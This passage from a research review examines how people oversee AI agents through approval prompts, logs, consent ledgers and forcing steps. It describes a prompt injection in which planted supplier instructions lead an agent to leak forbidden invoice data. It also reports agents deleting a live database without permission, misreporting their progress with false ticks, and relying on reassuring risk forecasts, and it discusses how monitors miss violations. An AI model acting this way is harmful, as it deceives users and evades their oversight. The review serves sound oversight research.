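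Approving each action did not help with the currency task unless people could also edit the plan. The missing transaction never came up for approval, and participants could not add a step once the agent had started. Approval prompts for file deletions have the same limitation, since people will not be asked about a backup that the agent should have made first but never proposed.

Taking part made people less confident in the plans and results and took more mental effort. The group that could change nothing was the most confident. But lower confidence did not bring better judgement. In all four groups, participants' trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan.

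### Summaries of a long log

An agent that works for several minutes can produce a log of dozens of steps, and people seldom read all of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking, and a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied what people miss and tried to design a better log. They used Magentic-UI, the experimental agent that asks for approval before irreversible actions. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

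In one study, participants ran several tasks at once and reviewed the results. They found the log repetitive and hard to return to. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, the log listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it although the basket contained only two.

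The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants correctly identified 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the specification. The specification also took the longest to review, at about nine minutes for a wrong answer compared with five for the linked text. The researchers tested each design with different questions, so the flowchart's may have been harder.

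The participants' explanations for their mistakes are more informative than the scores. Six of them said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. For example, the agent may have visited the right website but read the wrong line, which a flowchart would not show.

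### Finding errors faster and feeling surer of wrong answers

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could check anything in a web browser. The counts in the table below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

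| | Ordinary log | Redesigned log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

When participants identified a wrong answer, they did so about 15% faster with the redesigned log. But they accepted just as many wrong answers as with the ordinary log, and were more confident when they did. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so they could have rechecked the answers they doubted. With the redesigned log, people were about equally sure of the right and wrong answers they accepted.

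These figures come from very few decisions. The true time saving could be zero, and the effect on confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

The two results can occur together because the redesigned log made it easier to check whatever it listed. If a screenshot contradicted the agent's answer, a link could take the reader to it sooner. But the ticks relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reader saw a green tick. If the error lay in something the specification left out, no link led to it. In both cases, a reader could check the whole list, find nothing wrong and reasonably feel they had been thorough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the wrong ticks raised confidence, but they did not test a version without them.

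A hypothetical example shows how a reader could trust a full set of ticks too much. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and 95% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones have a full set of ticks. An answer with a full set then has a 44% chance of being wrong, down from 50%. A reader who thinks an independent inspector awarded the ticks might assume that only 10% of wrong answers would get a full set, and so would put the chance of an error at about 10%.

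The rise in confidence meets the definition of false reassurance. It did not lead participants to accept more wrong answers, but it might do so outside the laboratory. Many participants opened a browser and repeated the agent's search because the study gave them time, and a user who feels sure is less likely to do this. Participants also knew they had to judge whether each answer was right, whereas someone approving a routine action may not be looking for a mistake.

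### Watching the agent instead of the page

Even an accurate log cannot prevent irreversible damage if people read it only afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 published incidents with AI agents, describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's live database in July 2025 and then reported that it had done so without permission. The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

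Someone who watches the agent work can stop it in time, but only if they notice the problem as it happens. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with dark patterns, which are manipulative designs such as a box already ticked to share the user's data or a form that makes optional registration look compulsory. The researchers built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two participants, who did not know the study's purpose, used eight of the sites alone and supervised an agent on the other eight.

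The agent was Operator, OpenAI's web agent. Supervisors watched a recording of its work, with its text in one panel and its actions in the other. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping the task as disagreement.

Averaged over the 16 traps, the avoidance rate was 72% when people worked alone and 85% when they supervised. The rate was higher with supervision on ten traps, lower on two and the same on four. Avoidance of the pre-ticked box rose from 33% to 80%, but avoidance of the unnecessary registration fell from 40% to 25%. Only about ten to twelve people faced each trap in each condition, so the average is more reliable than the figure for any one trap.

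Much of the improvement may have come from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the traps and stopped to ask the user about the other five. A supervisor could do well on the 11 by leaving it alone. On the other five, supervisors avoided the trap 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Participants almost always examined what the agent was doing when it explicitly asked for confirmation, so a well-timed question probably helped.

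Supervisors also often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This kept them out of some traps they had not recognised. Every website contained a trap, so the study cannot show whether the same caution would have made them end many harmless tasks.

Supervisors also saw less of the page. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they answered "No" 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. One had accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the website later and realised the bags might be too small. "I did not even see other ones," a participant said of the products the agent had passed over. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, a narrowing of attention to one part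 of a scene.

### Adding the agent's reasons

The supervisors' screen showed what Operator was doing but not why. Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess its reasons, and one assumed Operator had chosen a product because it was the cheapest. Tang and colleagues argue that guessing took up attention people could have spent on the page.

Written reasons might have spared supervisors the guessing, but would not always have revealed the trap. In tests without supervisors, none of the six agents whose reasoning was examined recognised the manipulation in more than six of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o got past one page of emotional language with the explanation that it was choosing the first item at a reasonable price, which would have told a supervisor nothing about the trap. Two other models noted that the data-sharing box was already ticked and left it that way. Their reasoning could have been very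 useful to a supervisor because it mentioned the box.

Designers therefore have to choose which parts of an agent's thinking to display. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) set out these choices in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*. They reviewed eleven agents, interviewed eight practitioners and observed 20 people using a mock agent that a researcher secretly operated. They distinguish descriptions of the agent's actions from explanations of its reasoning, which can include the sources it consulted and how uncertain it is. They list risk indicators separately, among the controls that help a user decide whether to let the agent proceed.

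The distinction is useful for risk analyses because a verdict such as "The risk of this action is low" may reveal nothing about the reasoning behind it. However, the work by Liang and colleagues describes design options without establishing which of them help people catch mistakes.

### When a risk analysis directs attention to the wrong place

A risk analysis, like a plan or a log, influences where its reader looks. Suppose the agent had written, "The main risk is that the audio editor is open and could crash." The user checks that the editor is closed, approves the command, and loses the recordings, even though the warning was specific and the user acted on it. If the agent had instead written that it was assuming the folder held only temporary files, the user would have saved the recordings by spending the same minute checking the folder.

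The evidence that text helps when it points to the error comes mainly from the logs. Participants seemed to find errors faster when links took them to the relevant evidence, and two used the list of assumptions to find mistakes. Results from the supervised web agent also give some support, because people did better when Operator stopped at a trap and asked them to decide.

When the error lies elsewhere, the evidence of harm mostly concerns what people notice and how confident they are. Supervisors overlooked products the agent had not chosen, and readers of the redesigned log became more confident in wrong answers. Neither study found that people made more bad decisions overall. Both were small and gave people time and a clear reason to pay attention, so they may understate the harm to a busy reviewer. The trip to Japan shows a related danger, since a person who approved the task because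 its plan was correct would have overlooked the itinerary.

An agent can list what it assumed and what it did not check, which can help a reviewer find mistakes the agent does not know about. Participants in the log studies particularly liked seeing the assumptions, and some wanted to know more about what the agent had looked for and failed to find. Two became suspicious when the list was short or empty, thinking that it probably left something out. The simulator participants, by contrast, had taken a missing message to mean that all was well. A reviewer who expects every deletion to come with at least one assumption might instead investigate when none is listed.

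## Approval screens that state the consequence of an action

An agent can list an assumption only if it knows it is making one, and an agent that has misread a folder or document is often unaware of its assumption. Software that records the agent's actions avoids this problem because the record does not depend on what the agent believes. Hossain and colleagues used such records to build an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which states an action's consequences in a sentence or two. Their experiment is the closest published test of whether text about consequences helps a reviewer, although software writes the text instead of the agent.

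### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

In the paper's main example, an agent is reconciling supplier invoices, and its user has said that an outside auditor should receive "summary totals only". An attacker has planted instructions in a note from one supplier. The agent follows them, copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request does not show that the file contains data the user had forbidden the agent to send.

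Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A payment to a forbidden recipient is a local violation, because a reviewer can recognise it from the request alone.

### How the software builds the statement

A recorder logs the exact inputs and effects of each operation that the agent's tools carry out, and does not use the agent's description of what it did. A tracker then works out where each file came from. If the agent reads three documents and writes report.csv, the tracker counts all three as sources, even if the agent copied from only one. The tracker is designed to overcount so that a sensitive source never drops out of the record.

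Before a consequential action, a monitor combines this history with the proposed action and checks the result against the user's original instructions. It classifies the action as allowed, as a violation or, if the records are incomplete, as unknown.

The reviewer doesn't see this verdict. The screen displays the user's instructions word for word, then the history of the files beside a card listing the tool, file and recipient. The consequence statement is directly above the buttons. For the invoices, it begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The screen highlights the two recorded events behind the statement, and the reviewer can open them. The reviewer has to notice that raw rows are not summary totals.

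The statement is therefore a description, not a judgement like "The risk of this action is low". For the disk-space request, the same approach could produce "This would delete 60 GB. No recorded step has opened this folder." The user would then have learned of the gap in the agent's knowledge even if the agent had not noticed it. But the monitor could not have classed the deletion as a violation, because the user had never said to keep the recordings.

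### Eighty reviewers and four screens

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each version of the screen to a different group of 20. After two practice trials, each person judged 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were harmful. This produced 960 decisions.

The simplest of the four screens was the conventional prompt, which gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact inputs to the tool, and the third added the user's instructions and a complete log in time order. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as that log, but linked them and stated the action's consequence.

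| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Gap (percentage points) | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 | 57.1% | 16 s |
| Exact inputs added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 | 67.9% | 23 s |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 | 76.7% | 39 s |
| Same facts, linked, with consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 | 81.7% | 33 s |

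The approval rate fell by about 31 points for unsafe requests and about six for legitimate ones, so reviewers got better at telling them apart and did not simply refuse more. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Only the last step included the consequence statement, and that step as a whole accounted for about eight of the 31 points.

Two-thirds of the harmful requests were cumulative violations, which nobody could have recognised from the short description. Some of the early improvement therefore shows only that people need the relevant facts to judge a request. The result is still useful for deciding what agents' descriptions should include, because an accurate description of the next step was not enough.

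The last step is the fairest test of the statement because both screens showed the same facts. Participants approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 with the log. Adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the data were compatible with anything from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. A rough calculation from that interval gives about a 90% chance that the ledger helped. The estimated loss of legitimate approvals was 1.7 points, but it could plausibly have been as large as 10.9. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

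Even if the improvement is real, the sentence may not be the only cause, because the ledger also rearranged the history and highlighted the events that mattered. Testing the sentence alone would require a version with the same layout and highlighting but without the sentence.

Participants decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log. They found the two about equally demanding, and both much more demanding than the short description. Their confidence also matched their results better with the ledger, whereas the redesigned log tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made people surer of the wrong answers they accepted. One likely reason is that the agent's ticks in that log were sometimes wrong, while every consequence statement in the ledger was correct.

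The ledger did not help with the hardest requests, in which a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for these cases and that a diagram of the steps might work better.

### When the monitor misses something

In real use, the monitor would have to find each consequence on its own. The researchers tested it separately, without human reviewers, at 120 points where an agent was about to commit a violation. It detected 107 of these, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. At 120 comparable harmless points, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

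The earlier formula for risk text, *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, gives a rough estimate of how much harm the monitor's misses could do. Here *q* is 89%, the share of violations detected, and *a* is 24.2%, the unsafe approval rate with a correct statement. If reviewers approved every harmful request the monitor missed, *b* would be 100% and the overall rate would be 32.4%, almost the same as the 32.5% for the plain log. So even if reviewers trusted a monitor this good completely, they would do no worse than with the log.

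The margin disappears when the records have gaps. When part of the record was missing, the monitor detected only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, or about 64%. The ledger would then do worse than the log if reviewers approved more than about 47% of the harmful requests the monitor missed, which they might well do if they had learned to rely on the statement. The calculation is rough because it combines two tests with different scenarios, but it shows that the case for the statement depends on how complete the records are.

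The monitor also needs the user's instructions. When the researchers removed the comparison with those instructions, it detected 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. They conclude that generic warnings about sensitive actions cannot replace the user's actual restriction.

A monitor that detects most violations could also block them without asking anyone. Used this way, it cut the harmful actions that two small agents carried out from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, each out of 120 runs under attack. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software handle the cases it can decide and sending people the "unknown" ones, with a description of the missing evidence.

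### The missing test

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect but confident statement could cause the automation bias that the ledger is meant to prevent. They call for a study that shows reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete statements and measures whether they notice. Searches of preprints in December 2026 found no such study with human reviewers, and none that varied an agent's own risk analysis. The searches did not cover company websites or the news, and companies may have run such tests privately.

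The closest comparison comes from *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), which used 15 language models in place of human reviewers. The models caught 30% of bad requests when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read text built from the recorded action. With the recorded text, however, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones.

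*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also comes close to a direct test, but it varied the agent's work rather than the text describing it. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly defective. Participants were often highly confident while missing the subtle defects. Some made only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had evidence of it but misread it. So a reviewer who responds to a warning by checking may still need to know which check to make.

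*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* varies risk forecasts and their explanations, but the readers are AI agents. In one recorded case, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it should publish something. In others, agents kept a dispute they had proposed, or repeated a filing they had already prepared, after similar forecasts. People may react differently, but in these cases the agents relied on a reassuring forecast instead of a check.

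### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The ledger makes evidence easier to use. Another approach is to make people think before they see an AI system's recommendation. Doctors have long used cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a pause to rule out another diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with AI advice. The 199 online workers in their analysis looked at photographs of meals and, for each meal, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing something else.

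Some participants had no AI. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation listing the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each of four replacements. The rest saw the same suggestion and explanation only after a forcing step, which was deciding for themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button to ask for the suggestion. Each person tried two versions of the screen.

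| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance, but people without AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, which implies that participants did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% instead of 72%). The three forcing steps did not differ measurably. On the complete decision, including the replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which chance could explain.

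Buçinca and colleagues report that people least liked the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the evidence for this trade-off is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations, but not as more difficult, and the differences in average liking and trust were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence comes mainly from correlations, in which people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. The effort could have put them off, but people who catch an AI making mistakes also have good reason to like it less.

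The benefit also depended on the person. On the complete decision, the forcing steps clearly helped only participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking.

In this task, the photograph was on the screen, so anyone who looked longer could spot the bread or rice that the AI had missed. An approval prompt for `rm -rf ~/Audio/cache` does not show the folder's contents, so studying the command for thirty seconds would not reveal the recordings. A user asked to decide first might also infer from the folder name that the files were disposable.

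### Forcing questions about an agent's plan

Forcing steps have not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who least enjoyed effortful thinking.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on material closer to an agent's own text. In the study, 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to pick a step and identify the assumption behind it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third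 group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

The results don't fully support the paper's summary, which says the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. People asked about assumptions accepted flawed plans significantly less often than people asked "what if", but neither group differed clearly from people who were asked nothing. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful.

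A model wrote the suggested assumptions, although participants could also enter their own. The suggestions make the question easier to answer but may limit people to assumptions the model can generate, and a list written by the agent has the same weakness. The experiment gives no good reason to expect that asking reviewers "What is the agent assuming?" will by itself make them catch more mistakes.

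### A proposal to design for the reviewer's attention

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs, and that developers should give both as much weight as the agent's abilities. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own.

Several of the proposed measures apply to a single approval. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose whether and when to see it. At high-stakes moments, they would answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The software would require explicit verification before a consequential step, and it might offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. Measures for the job as a whole include grouping related actions into one review, enforcing breaks, rotating staff,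 and keeping people who would benefit from an approval away from the decision.

The meal experiment gives some support to deciding before seeing the advice and to choosing when to see it, but the experiment on AI plans gives little support to questions about assumptions. Mitchell and colleagues do not rely on any one measure, and point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors still work after a reviewer's judgement has declined.

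Another concern is what agents learn from careless approvals. A tired reviewer may accept any fluent rationale. If developers then treat the approval as a sign of success, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer more careless. One suggested way to detect this is to track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers show signs of fatigue. Nobody has shown that the whole cycle happens, but each step is plausible.

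Some people object that users will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. The reply is reasonable, but a stronger one may be that users can get slower feedback from agents. Someone who clicks on a bad search result usually finds out at once, but the user who approved the deletion of the audio folder found out two weeks later.

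Other critics argue that better explanations, reasoning traces and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people rarely read every detail, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface prevents fatigue in a long session. The ledger results fit both positions. Better-organised evidence seemed to help, but reviewers who had it still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests after only 12 decisions.

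### The price in seconds, and who would pay it

Whether a slower screen is worth the extra time depends on the stakes. If median times are treated as averages, the ledger took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description. Suppose 2% of actions are harmful and each wrong refusal takes two minutes of the user's time. At the rates in the experiment, the ledger is worth using if the average loss from a harmful action is more than about an hour of the user's time. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the loss would have to exceed about 21 hours. The ledger could therefore be justified for deleting folders or sending confidential files, but not for edits the user can undo.

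Forty prompts would take about 22 minutes with the ledger and 11 with the short description, and a compulsory 30-second wait on each prompt would add another 20. Developers who already find approval prompts tedious are unlikely to accept such delays for every command.

Many users have given up on prompts much shorter than ones that state consequences. Of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 involved actions that the user had set the agent to approve automatically, because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. Prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files contributed to 31 reports. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many prompts with too little information drive people to allow everything. Stating the consequence adds the missing information but makes each prompt longer, so there would have to be fewer of them.

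Salerno and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their interviews and survey. They recommend making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting the user. At the rates estimated earlier, a classifier like Anthropic's would send about 21 of 1,000 actions to the reviewer, who could read full consequence screens for all 21 in about 12 minutes.

Employers can require a slower approval screen that private users would switch off. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that financial firms claiming human approval as a safeguard should have evidence for it, including how long approvals take, how often staff edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows the affected resource and the consequence of the action. These records could show that staff are clicking through a step meant to make them think.

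But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure. A reviewer who knows the firm tracks approval times can leave the prompt open for 30 seconds and read something else. They also recommend removing productivity targets that reward quick approval. While those targets remain, an employee has little reason to use the extra seconds well.
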